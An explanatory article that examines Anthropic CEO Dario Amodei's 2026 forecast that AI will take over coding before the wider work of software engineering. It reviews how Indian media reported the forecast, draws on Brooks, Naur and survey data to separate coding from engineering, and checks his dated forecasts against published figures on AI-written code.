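# Dario Amodei on coding, software engineering and what young people should study

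## What Amodei was asked and what he answered

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. On 24 February 2026 the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath published a long interview with him. Amodei forecast that AI would take over coding first and the broader work of software engineering later, and he suggested where people in their twenties might look for a career. Indian news sites reported the forecast within a day, and at least two outlets ran it as news again in July.

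Amodei came to AI from biology. He studied physics as an undergraduate, earned a doctorate in biophysics, and then did research at Stanford Medical School, intending to become a professor. He told Kamath that proteins were so complicated he had begun to despair of humans ever understanding them, and that the early successes of neural networks made him think AI might. He worked at the Chinese technology company Baidu and for a year at Google, then joined OpenAI (which later released ChatGPT) a few months after it started. He says he led research there for several years before leaving with a few colleagues to found Anthropic.

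Kamath co-founded Zerodha, an Indian stockbroker, and hosts the podcast series *People by WTF*. He isn't a programmer, and had recently hired a developer to sit with him for a couple of hours a day and push him to learn the new AI tools. He told Amodei that his audience is aspiring entrepreneurs in India, and he asked about careers with a listener of 20 or 25 in mind. The two men talked in Bangalore, according to Kamath's description of the episode. Kamath grew up in the city and watched the IT services industry become one of its big employers.

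An AI model, as the two men used the term, is a very large mathematical function that a computer tunes on huge amounts of text and other data until its output becomes useful. Nobody programs the answers in. Amodei compared the process to a chemical reaction with three ingredients, data, computing power and model size, which yields a more capable model when all three are increased in proportion. A plain chatbot built on such a model only returns text, while a coding agent uses tools to read files and to write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input.

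Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the interview that software engineers had adopted it widely in the year since its release. Anthropic's staff first made it for themselves, and Amodei told Kamath that writing code all day had given them a special insight into how to use models for the job. Programmers run it from a command line, a window in which the user types instructions to the computer. Kamath had struggled with that, and enough other people without a technical background had the same trouble that Anthropic released Cowork, a friendlier version on the same engine. Amodei had a commercial stake in his forecasts about software engineering because his company sells a leading tool for it. He had just mentioned that Anthropic's users and revenue in India had doubled since October.

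### The exchange in order

The fullest written record is a third-party transcript by The Singju Post (2026). It contains errors (one AI tool appears as both OpenClaw and OpenCloud in the same sentence), and its editors have tidied the speech. It can be partly checked against quotations published elsewhere. The Indian broadcaster NDTV kept some of Amodei's false starts in its report of 24 February, which suggests that someone there worked from the recording, and the passages it quotes match the transcript in substance. The best-known sentence, on coding going first, is worded identically in the transcript and two other Indian reports.

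The career question came late in the conversation, just after an exchange about India's IT services companies that helps explain the answer. Kamath had asked whether those companies were like the man who runs a steam engine, who is needed at first but matters less and less as the machine gets simpler. Amodei conceded that the range of work AI agents can automate will keep growing, and called this a problem for everyone, including Anthropic. But he thought that client relationships, knowledge of how institutions work and anything in the physical world would become more valuable as software got easier to write. He cited Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that have not been sped up limit how much faster the whole can become.

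Kamath was not fully convinced. If an AI already handles some of his conversations, he said, agents might well end up maintaining most business relationships too. Amodei replied that AI had become better than radiologists at reading scans, yet there are not fewer radiologists, because they now walk patients through the results. But he conceded that in the long run AI might be better than most humans at basically everything, including robotics and "the human touch", and called that "possible, maybe even likely". He recommended work centred on people after he had already said that AI might eventually be able to do it too. He wanted to take things one step at a time, watching what AI does and adapting to it.

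Amodei then advised founders to build applications on top of AI models, since a new model every two or three months makes something possible that wasn't before. He warned them against a thin layer of design around Claude, which anyone could copy. He said a product should be based on something Anthropic would find hard or inefficient to do itself, such as biology research or compliance with financial regulation.

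Kamath then turned to his younger listeners and asked which industries AI will disrupt and which still have some time left. He wanted to know what book to read, which college to go to and what skill to learn to gain an advantage, even a short-lived one. Amodei began with "tasks that are human-centered", meaning tasks that involve relating to people. He said that code and software engineering were becoming more and more AI-focused, as were mathematics and science. He did not yet distinguish between coding and software engineering.

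Kamath asked Amodei whether he meant coding or engineering, and whether the part going away was coding or the architect's role. Roughly, coding here means writing a program once somebody has decided what it should do, and software engineering means the whole job around it. Amodei accepted the distinction and gave an order of events but no dates. He said coding "is going away first", then rephrased this as "is being done by the AI models first". The broader task of software engineering "will take longer", he said, but he added, "I think doing that end to end is going to happen as well."

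But Amodei said that elements of design may still be present, as may making something useful to users, knowing what the demand is, and managing teams of AI models. He cited comparative advantage, which economists use to explain why people can still have work alongside something that outperforms them. He said a person who does only 5% of a task while AI does the other 95% becomes 20 times more productive, but that "it becomes harder" when AI does 99%.

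He didn't explain how the list of surviving human work fits with AI doing the whole job end to end. The most natural reading is that he was describing a period, perhaps a long one, in which people keep a valuable but shrinking share of the work before full automation. His remark about 99% supports this reading. But he said "may" about the human share and "going to happen" about the automation, so he put more emphasis on the automation and didn't promise that the work on the list would survive.

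He then returned to human-centred work and added work in the physical world, or a mix of the two tied together by analytical skills, as with the radiologists.

Only after all this did Kamath make himself the example. Suppose he were 25 and picking a profession. What should he study? He wanted "a capitalistic win in the next decade", and he ruled out anything with a physical interface. Amodei's reply had four parts:

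- anything that involves building on AI;
- some other part of the AI supply chain, with semiconductors as his example;
- the very human-centred professions;
- basic critical thinking, which in a world where AI can generate anything "may be the most important thing to success".

The second item doesn't fit the question well. Kamath had just asked for something without a physical side, but Amodei recommended chips partly because they involve the physical world and "more traditional engineering, not software engineering". He used the phrase in the fourth item more narrowly than usual, to mean having the street smarts not to fall for fake images and videos, hold false beliefs or get scammed. Kamath had asked about books, colleges and subjects, but Amodei didn't name a book, college or degree.

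Kamath suggested that every invention kills some human skill, as calculators killed arithmetic, and asked which one AI was killing. Amodei wasn't sure about the premise. He said he still does sums in his head because it keeps the numbers in his train of thought. But he granted that careless use of AI can cost people their skills. He said Anthropic's studies had found that people lost coding skills with some ways of using a model but not with others. He added that you can still learn something even if an AI will always be better at it than you. During the conversation, he never told anyone not to learn to program.

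### What the coverage kept

Kamath described the episode in blunter terms than Amodei used. He wrote that Amodei argued coding is "a dying skill" and critical thinking is "our last real edge", but neither phrase is in the transcript. "A dying skill" is a fair paraphrase of Amodei's initial "going away", but it fits his corrected wording poorly, since that was about who does the coding.

The title Kamath chose for the video refers to Amodei's image for AI of human-level intelligence, not to careers. Amodei described a tsunami already visible on the horizon while people explain it away as a trick of the light. Flecto's *The AI Tsunami is Here & Society Isn't Ready* (2026), a summary page for the video, carries Kamath's title and lists a running time of an hour and eight minutes. Much of the February coverage led with the tsunami and treated the career advice as secondary or left it out. An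 example is The Free Press Journal's *‘AI Tsunami’ Is Coming; World Dangerously Underprepared* (2026), a story from the news agency IANS.

Most headlines that led with careers left out the second stage of Amodei's forecast, in which AI takes over the rest of software engineering after coding. The shortest version is Inshorts' *Anthropic CEO shares career advice for Indian students*, whose headline ends with "coding is going away" and omits the word "first", so readers can't tell that a second stage follows. The item below it quotes the list of things that may remain, from design to managing AI models, which makes the wider job look safe. TelecomLive's *‘Coding goes away first, engineering takes longer,’ warns Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* has the order right, but it puts a condensed version of his words in quotation marks and leaves out his prediction that AI will do the engineering too. A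 student who saw only that headline could reasonably conclude that engineering is a safe choice.

Northeast Herald's *As AI takes over tech* opened with the recommendation of careers related to people and quoted the sentence on coding from other media. The Mainstream's *Anthropic CEO highlights future career paths for students* (2026) came closest to reporting the full forecast. It quoted the same sentence and mentioned end-to-end automation, but reported only that this "will take more time", leaving out Amodei's stronger claim that AI will do all of the broader job.

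NDTV's first report wrongly assigned some of the human work to AI. It said AI models will do software engineering, then added Amodei's words about design, usefulness to users, demand and managing teams of models to the same sentence, as if the AI would do those tasks too. Amodei had offered them as the part that may be left to people, and his argument about the last 5% depends on that. NDTV also softened the end-to-end claim, writing that software engineering "will also be affected" in the long run.

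A second NDTV report, on 25 February, made different errors. It presented Amodei's list of what may remain as an instruction about where people should focus, and added "system-level thinking", which he never mentioned. It also recast Kamath's question as one about building "a safe future". Kamath had asked for a tailwind and said that a brief one would do. His question was more about profit than safety, and Amodei answered it by discussing where money and demand might flow.

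The least reliable account is Firstpost's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI may outperform humans* (2026). It quotes several sentences that aren't in the transcript, including a closing line that "the challenge isn't to outcompete AI". One of these invented quotes reverses his meaning and makes it more comforting. Firstpost has Amodei saying that as AI goes from 95% to 99%, the human role narrows "but becomes even more important", when he actually said that things get harder at 99%.

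On 11 July, four and a half months after the interview, India Blooms' *'Coding is going away first'* (2026) repeated the forecast as a "stark AI warning to young professionals". Its keywords include Kamath's podcast, so the source is the February conversation, but the headline and summary are in the present tense and don't date the remark. The summary also says Amodei urged young people to develop skills that complement AI instead of competing with it, but that advice isn't in the transcript either. It resembles the paraphrases NDTV and Firstpost printed in February, and reports may well have copied it from one another without checking the recording.

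On the same day Madhyamam (2026), a newspaper in Kerala, published its own report. Its Malayalam headline translates roughly as "First coding will disappear, then software engineering too", followed by a description of this as a warning from Anthropic's CEO. It summarizes the forecast better than most of the February headlines because it includes both stages. But the story carries a San Francisco dateline, which makes a remark from Bangalore look like fresh news from Anthropic's home city. The quotation in its summary also opens with a word meaning "soon", although Amodei had told Kamath only which would go first, not when.

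## Where coding ends and software engineering begins

Coding is part of software engineering, though Kamath asked Amodei to treat coding and engineering as "two completely different things". Coding is writing and changing program text to carry out a decision somebody has already made about what the program should do. Software engineering is the whole job of deciding what software to build, designing it, writing it, testing it, running it and keeping it working over years. An AI that takes over coding therefore takes over some of software engineering. People disagree about how much, partly because they disagree about where coding ends.

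Ivan Turkovic, a software engineer with more than twenty years of experience, defines coding in almost the same way, as "expressing a decided solution in a programming language". In the same post on his own blog, he criticised an earlier forecast by Amodei and complained that coding "was never the hard part".

The US government draws nearly the same line between two occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* page describes people who turn developers' designs into instructions a computer can follow, then test and correct the result. According to its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* page, developers analyse what users need, design each piece of a system, plan how the pieces fit together and maintain the program once it is in use. Writing code is "not their primary responsibility", though the Bureau adds that some of them do it. The Bureau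 counts about 14 developers for every programmer, so a great many developers must write code themselves, and most workplaces can't be assigning design to one person and coding to another.

### A clinic wants online rebooking

Suppose a clinic wants its patients to be able to rebook appointments online. The request fits in one sentence. The work might go like this:

| Step | What happens | Kind of work |
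|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask the staff | Receptionists explain that some appointments can't move without a phone call, because an interpreter is coming too | Wider engineering |
| 2. Set the rules | The clinic decides how late a patient may rebook and who gets the freed slot | Wider engineering |
| 3. Design | Somebody works out how the new page will exchange data with the old appointment system | Wider engineering |
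| 4. Write the page | Somebody turns the rules and the design into program text | Coding |
| 5. Write tests | Small programs check that the page follows the rules | Disputed |
| 6. Review | A second person reads the code before it goes live | Disputed |
| 7. Launch and run | Staff learn to use the page, and somebody watches for failures and break-ins | Wider engineering |
| 8. Trace a fault, two years later | Some patients get reminders with the wrong time, and somebody finds out why | Disputed |
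| 9. Decide what to do | The clinic chooses which program to change and whether to phone the patients affected | Wider engineering |
| 10. Make the change | Somebody rewrites one line | Coding |

Only steps 4 and 10 are plainly coding. Writing the page could take weeks and setting the rules an afternoon, so coding isn't necessarily a fifth of the work.

### Three older accounts of the difference

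Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system, divided the difficulties of software into essence and accident in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). The essential difficulty is working out a large set of interlocking concepts: what the data are, how they relate and what should happen to them. The accidental difficulty is putting those concepts into a form the machine accepts. Brooks wrote that the hard thing is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". For the clinic, deciding what counts as a free slot when the doctor is on call is an essential difficulty, and a missing bracket is an accidental one.

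Brooks predicted from this that no single development would make software work ten times more productive within a decade. A tool that only removes accidental work can speed up the work tenfold only if at least nine-tenths of it is accidental, and he doubted that it was. Programming languages closer to human notation had already removed the biggest share of accidental work, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. The remaining difficulty came from the nature of software. The clinic's page has to fit an appointment system that other people designed for their own reasons, and a better design for the page can't remove that complexity. Brooks thought the hardest part was deciding precisely what to build, because clients don't know what they want until they have tried a version or two.

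Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, thought it was a mistake to focus on the program text. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, which he called a theory. Someone who has this theory can say what each part of the program corresponds to outside the computer, justify why the part is the way it is, and see how best to meet a new demand. Naur used "programming" for the whole activity of design and implementation, so his claim is about software engineering in the sense used here.

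Naur's main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular machine. One group had written a good one, and a second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the full program text, the documentation and written discussions of the design, but in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities the documents explained at length and would have wrecked the program's structure. The original group spotted these problems at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without that advice, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible under their additions but no longer effective. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team holding its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it, and that nobody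 can rebuild the theory from the documents alone. This is a broad conclusion to draw from a few stories from his own experience and that of colleagues, although many people who have inherited someone else's code will recognise them.

In *Software Engineering at Google* (2020), Titus Winters and colleagues at Google describe software engineering as "programming integrated over time". They start by asking how long a piece of code needs to last, and reasonable answers range from minutes to decades, a factor of about 100,000. A script that somebody runs once is purely a programming problem, but over ten years most of the things a program depends on will change, and somebody has to be able to update it. They also distinguish software engineering by its scale, since many people work on the same code, and by its high-stakes decisions made with poor information. They note that a student's programs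 are usually used for only hours or days, and that someone who moves from startup to startup can have ten years' experience but almost none in maintaining software. Most of Kamath's listeners of 20 or 25 will therefore have practised coding far more than the rest of the job.

The same book explains Hyrum's Law: once a system has enough users, each thing it observably does will have somebody depending on it, whatever its makers promised. The fault in the clinic's system is a small example. When a patient rebooks, the system keeps the old appointment, marks it as moved and adds the new one. An older program that sends reminders takes the first appointment on the patient's list, which has always happened to be the newest, though nobody promised that order. Two years after the launch, a database upgrade changes the order. Patients who have rebooked then get a text message with the old time, even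 though the rebooking page still passes all its tests.

### How much of the week is coding

*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey from June and July 2024 that asked 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities in the past week. Coding took about 11% of the time, slightly less than meetings and other communication at 12%. Debugging took 9%, design 6% and code review 5%. The developers wanted to spend about 20% of the week coding. Only 8% of those invited replied, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

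Coding's share was nearly three times as large in a smaller survey. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) estimated that they spent 29% of a regular week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests.

Much of the spread comes from what each survey counts as coding. Kumar and colleagues listed debugging, writing tests and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) separately, so "coding" in their survey means writing new features. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which reviews several such studies, cites one in which coding, including debugging and refactoring, takes up more than 60% of working time. It also cites researchers who observed 78 professionals for 3,148 hours and found that about 58% of the time went on understanding existing programs.

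How much Amodei's first stage would raise output depends on how coding is defined. If AI did all the coding instantly and the other work took as long as before, a team that codes for 11% of its time would get through about 1.1 times as much work. At 29% the figure is 1.4, and at 60% it is 2.5. Even the broadest definition gives a gain well short of the tenfold improvement Brooks had in mind.

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers who used AI assistants, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025, with 95 people answering both times. Participants felt they were spending less time on most tasks, and 82% reported spending less time writing code. Their effort had shifted from creating code towards checking it. Vella and Blincoe propose a new category, "supervisory engineering work", for directing an AI, judging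 its output and correcting it. The findings are based on participants' impressions rather than measured hours, and they predate the current coding agents. The new category makes it harder to separate coding from software engineering, because telling an agent what to write can be design, and fixing its mistakes is still coding.

### Hard cases

Most disputed steps are easier to classify as coding or software engineering if one asks whether the person or AI doing them still has anything to decide.

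Debugging the clinic's reminders means finding the faulty line and changing it. Everyone agrees that a reminder should give the new time, so the change is coding. But finding the line requires knowing, or working out, why the old appointment is still on the list. Naur described a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who had worked with it for years diagnosed faults from what they knew and from the annotated program text, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Other groups regularly got stuck, even though they had the documents and full guidance from the producer.

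Testing divides in a similar way. Brooks had already classed testing the concept as essential and testing whether the code faithfully represents it as accidental. If the clinic's rule is that nobody may rebook within 24 hours of an appointment, writing a test for that rule is coding. Thinking to ask what happens when two patients choose the same slot in the same second is part of the wider job. The official definitions don't settle which job testing belongs to, since the Bureau lists it among the duties of programmers, developers and a separate occupation of testers.

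A reviewer who checks the clinic's code against its rules is completing the coding. If the reviewer points out that the new page duplicates something the appointment system already does and will cause trouble in three years, they are giving the kind of help the first compiler group gave the second.

Choosing a database is part of software engineering by any of these definitions, because it is a trade-off with consequences that last for years. But when the clinic hands over the coding, it can hand over some of these engineering decisions too. If it asks a coding agent for a rebooking page and doesn't mention a database, the agent will probably pick one, and the clinic's staff may not notice that there was a choice.

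Moving an old system to a new one causes the most trouble, though it looks like pure coding because the old system already shows what the new one should do. Brooks warned that clients who ask for a new system to work just like the old one never want exactly that. By Hyrum's Law, the new system also has to reproduce the old one's accidental behavior, such as the order of the clinic's appointment list, or somebody has to find out who relies on it. Naur advised throwing the old code away and letting a new team solve the problem afresh, because fitting a theory to existing code is slow and frustrating.

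Coding agents may have weakened that advice. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026) reports on a five-month trial of Claude Code with 500 participants, who returned 405 survey responses. Of the feedback on how well the agent understood large bodies of code during modernisation work, 73.3% was positive. These are users' opinions, and the users were there to supply what the agent missed, so the result barely affects Naur's claim that the theory can't be recovered from documents alone. But his practical advice depended on how much effort reading takes, and it now takes less.

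### Is a precise specification already a program?

Sorting the steps by who decides what assumes that somebody can finish deciding before the coding starts, which many programmers would deny. A computer has to do something in every case, including those the clinic never thought about. Instructions that settled every case would be about as detailed as the program, so writing them would be programming, even in English. Brooks quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who called automatic programming a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than people had before. Parnas argued that in most cases people have to specify how to solve the problem, not just state it. If he is right, people will still code with AI, but at a higher level, and the work will look more like writing careful instructions.

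Compilers are a precedent for automating part of a programmer's work. Early programmers wrote instructions for one particular machine. Compilers for languages such as Fortran later produced those instructions, and people still called their work programming. Someone who predicted in the 1950s that machines would take over writing machine instructions would have been right, but that would have been a poor reason to avoid the profession.

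Grady Booch made this argument in an early 2026 episode of The Pragmatic Engineer podcast, *The third golden age of software engineering*. Booch is IBM's chief scientist for software engineering and co-created the Unified Modeling Language, a standard notation for drawing software designs. He was responding to Amodei's January claim that AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, not to the conversation with Kamath. Booch said that developers also feared for their jobs when compilers arrived, and that AI tools again raise the level at which people work. "Your tools are changing, but your problems are not," he told developers. He expects more demand for engineers who can manage large systems, including the people in them.

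Some evidence at the time supported his picture. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) draws on observations of 13 developers and a survey of 99, all with at least three years' professional experience. The developers planned the work, supervised their agents closely, gave them only a few tasks at a time and kept them away from the most important business logic. These findings describe how people worked with the agents of 2025, and the paper warns that the tools were changing fast.

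Booch did call the delivery pipeline, which puts finished code into use, "low hanging fruit" for automation, and said that people who work on it will need new skills. Running software is part of the wider job of software engineering, so he and Amodei are closer on this point than the exchange suggests.

The argument from specifications shows that somebody or something has to settle every case, but not that a person has to. It is therefore no objection to the second stage of Amodei's forecast, in which AI does the whole job end to end. A compiler translates only complete statements, but an AI model accepts "let patients rebook online" and fills the gaps itself, as human programmers do with the vague requests they get.

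Brooks's account also supports Amodei. If clients learn what they want by trying versions, a tool that produces a working version in an hour eases the essential difficulty as well as the accidental one. Brooks expected little from AI because he thought of it as help with expression, or as sets of rules taken from experts, and neither describes a system that can question the receptionists and propose the rules. Booch also said that current tools had mostly learned from problems people had already solved many times. That may have been fair in early 2026, but better models could make it false, so it can't support a conclusion about where the profession ends up.

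People would still make some decisions for reasons unrelated to ability. For example, somebody with authority at the clinic has to decide whether a cancer patient may postpone treatment with two taps on a phone. But that person is a doctor or a manager, and Booch's argument doesn't address the possibility that such decisions stay with people who aren't software engineers.

### What Amodei's list leaves out

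In the clinic example, Amodei's list of what may remain for people would cover asking the staff, setting the rules, designing the page and supervising whatever writes it. He didn't mention security, keeping the page running, tracing the reminder fault or moving everything to a new system. A person managing a team of models might oversee those tasks, but the models would do them.

Amodei was answering off the cuff and didn't mean his list as a definition. But Winters and colleagues say that engineering differs from programming mainly in the work done in the years after launch, and his list includes almost none of that work. A student who treated the list as a description of software engineering would prepare for the first few weeks of the clinic's project but not for the morning when the reminders go wrong.

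## What "going away" can mean, and how the forecasts have fared

A student who hears that coding is going away may think AI will type the code, or that nobody will hire programmers. Amodei had separated these meanings in another interview that February, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he complained that people had repeatedly misunderstood his predictions about code, and he laid out a spectrum with five points:

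1. AI writes 90% of the code.
2. AI writes all of the code.
3. AI does 90% of software engineers' tasks end to end, including things like setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does all of the tasks that software engineers have today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

He called the first "a very weak criterion". He expects the last to happen as well, but gave no date for it.

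His comments to Kamath fit this list fairly well. "Coding is being done by the AI models first" matches the steps where AI writes most and then all of the code. Doing the broader job end to end matches the step where AI takes over the engineers' other tasks. He didn't tell Kamath that demand for engineers would fall by 90%, although many people will take "going away" to mean that.

None of these stages guarantees the next. The last tenth of the code can take much more than a tenth of the effort, because people tend to keep the parts they least trust a machine to write. Even when AI writes all of the code, the rest of the job remains. Patel pointed out that compilers already write all of the machine's instructions, and Amodei agreed that the number of lines AI writes is different from the gain in productivity.

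Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) measured part of that difference in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but output and employment changed by less than the coding gains would suggest. With coding agents, code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision.

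The last 10% of engineers' tasks may be hard to automate because they are likely to be the ones AI is worst at. Amodei told Patel he was very confident about verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check automatically, for example by running tests. He was slightly less sure about other tasks. He said that even if AI did everything engineers do today, engineers could move on to new, higher-level work such as managing.

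The stages could also arrive out of order. If AI did 90% of the tasks and customers wanted no more software than before, a tenth of the engineers would be enough, so demand for them would fall by 90% while people still did some of the work. If customers instead wanted ten times as much software, employment would stay about the same.

### Engineers who write no code, and a speed-up of 15 to 20%

Amodei told Patel that some engineers at Anthropic don't write any code. In the same conversation, he guessed that coding models gave "a 15-20% total factor speed up", up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Patel had asked why no AI company pulls ahead for long if its tools are so good, so Amodei was probably talking about how fast a whole company progresses, which also depends on computing power.

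Both statements can be true. By Amdahl's law, removing a step that took 13 to 17% of the time speeds up the whole process by 15 to 20%. So the estimate fits a company where writing code was about a sixth of the work and now takes no time. It fits equally well if coding was half the work and AI made it only about 1.5 times as fast, because people still had to give instructions and check the results.

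In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who put their productivity gain at 50%, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. Around the same time, Amodei thought the total speed-up was 5%. Some of the difference arises because one person's output isn't the same as a company's progress, but people also misjudge their own speed. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Patel raised this result with Amodei, who answered that the gains inside Anthropic were "really unambiguous" and that commercial pressure left no time for feeling productive without being productive. METR (2026) still considers surveys useful, but warns that it's hard to tell how far they overestimate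 the gains.

The newer figures are higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day (adding it to the shared version that everyone uses) as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it, which the company also thought was somewhat too high.

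Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for a researcher's total output. His simplest model assumes that people spent half their time coding before AI, and that output is the square root of code times the square root of all other work. If code goes up eightfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The model lets people make up for a shortage of other work with more code, within limits. The eightfold rise rules out a model in which research needs the two in fixed proportions, because people who had spent half their time coding could then have at most doubled their code.

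The 2.8 estimate barely changes when Kwa varies how easily code can replace other work. It drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It drops to around 2 if AI also pads its code as much as it seems to have done in METR's early experiment, where developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Some of the new code also has little value, such as a diagram of a project's tasks that nobody would have drawn by hand. Kwa settles on about 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree.

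A company's progress speeds up by less than its researchers do, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa borrows a formula under which a company progresses about 1.8 times as fast when its researchers are 2.8 times as productive. Anthropic said in April that its speed-up was "well short" of a lasting doubling. This is consistent with considerable growth since February, but also with Amodei's 15 to 20% having been too low to begin with. Either way, the speed-up is far smaller than the rise in the amount of code.

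### Ninety per cent of whose code?

Amodei made his best-known dated forecast on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He expected that "in three to six months" AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and said that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". The first deadline was therefore 10 September 2025 at the latest, and the second was 10 March 2026.

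He had already outlined the forecast he would give Kamath a year later. He expected that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions, fit their work in with other people's code and judge whether a design was secure. But he expected AI to eventually take over "all those little islands" too.

People still argue about whose code he meant, though it is more natural to read the forecast as one about the industry. He introduced it with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience, but he was answering a question about jobs in general and spoke of a "world" in which AI writes the code. The press took it as an industry forecast at the time. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported it as 90% of all code produced, and quoted IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who expected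 20 to 30%. Amodei later told Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", naming Anthropic and many users of its models. He wouldn't have needed that qualification if he had meant only Anthropic.

He also told Patel that he had made the forecast "eight or nine months ago", but it had been eleven. The error matters a little because it moves the deadline closer to the end of 2025, when the tools were better.

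A share of code is the percentage of new lines written by AI. It doesn't measure time saved or jobs lost, and the published figures don't all count the same thing. Besides Fore and Anthropic, the table draws on Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026), EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) and Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026).

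| Date | Whose code | AI's share | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google | Over 25% | Chief executive's figure for new code | Fore |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | About 30% | Chief executive's figure | Nolan |
| 2025 | Respondents to a survey by Sonar | 42% | Their own estimates, including code AI "significantly assisted" | EconoTimes |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | Chief executive's figure for new code | EconoTimes |
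| January 2026 | US programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site | About 29% | Study of functions in the language Python | Nolan |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | 70–90% | Spokesperson's figure for the whole company | Nolan |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | New code, which engineers must approve | EconoTimes |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Lines merged into its codebase | Anthropic |
| 2026 | Respondents to a survey by JetBrains | 47% | Survey answers about new code | Cross |

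The forecast of 90% by September 2025 was badly wrong for the industry. More than a year after the deadline, the newest broad survey puts AI's share of code at just under half, and EconoTimes notes that nobody has measured the industry as a whole. Krishna's forecast was much closer in 2025, but the 2026 figures are higher than he predicted.

The forecast was roughly right at Anthropic, though possibly some months late. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI wrote all of his code and "pretty much 100%" of the company's, while the spokesperson gave Nolan the lower range in the table. Anthropic explains that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. The figure of over 80% covers only lines it can trace to Claude, and other automatic tools wrote some of the rest. By March 2026, AI was writing "essentially all" of the code for some engineers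 and teams, and close to that for the company as a whole.

AI's share of code rose everywhere, as forecast. At Google it tripled in about a year, and at Anthropic it was in the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code entirely once AI's code is as good as theirs, and in mid-2026 many of its staff thought it roughly was.

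### Two dates for the whole job

At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end, according to the forum's transcript. That window runs from July 2026 to January 2027, so as of early December a few weeks remain.

The scope is unclear here too. Amodei had just been talking about engineers inside Anthropic who let the model write their code, but Nolan reported the forecast as one about the industry. The forecast is also hard to score because Amodei opened with "I don't know" and didn't specify whether the "most" in "most, maybe all" referred to tasks, hours or something else.

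The closest thing to a measurement comes from Anthropic itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed ways for outsiders to track how much of AI research and development is done by AI. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported the main result, and *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives more of the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was.

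Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. It led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It didn't do any of the measured work fully on its own. The index includes research as well as software engineering, so the share for engineering alone could be higher. The grading also isn't neutral, because the company had one of its models grade another's role. Even so, 26% could count as "most" only on a very generous reading.

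Anthropic's data on its customers are older and less dramatic. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Even if models could do the whole job by the summer, most people in these sessions weren't yet using them that way. The study didn't test what the models can do when left alone.

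Amodei's "maybe all" forecast looks almost certain to miss its deadline, and his "most" forecast has not come true on any published measure of how people work. However, the rise from under 1% to 26% in half a year means he could be wrong by months rather than years.

He gave Patel a slower schedule weeks after Davos. On "end-to-end coding", he thought "we'll be there in one or two years", meaning between February 2027 and February 2028, and he saw no way it could take ten. This forecast, which isn't due yet, is about what models can do, so a low share of AI-written code at banks or hospitals in 2028 wouldn't refute it.

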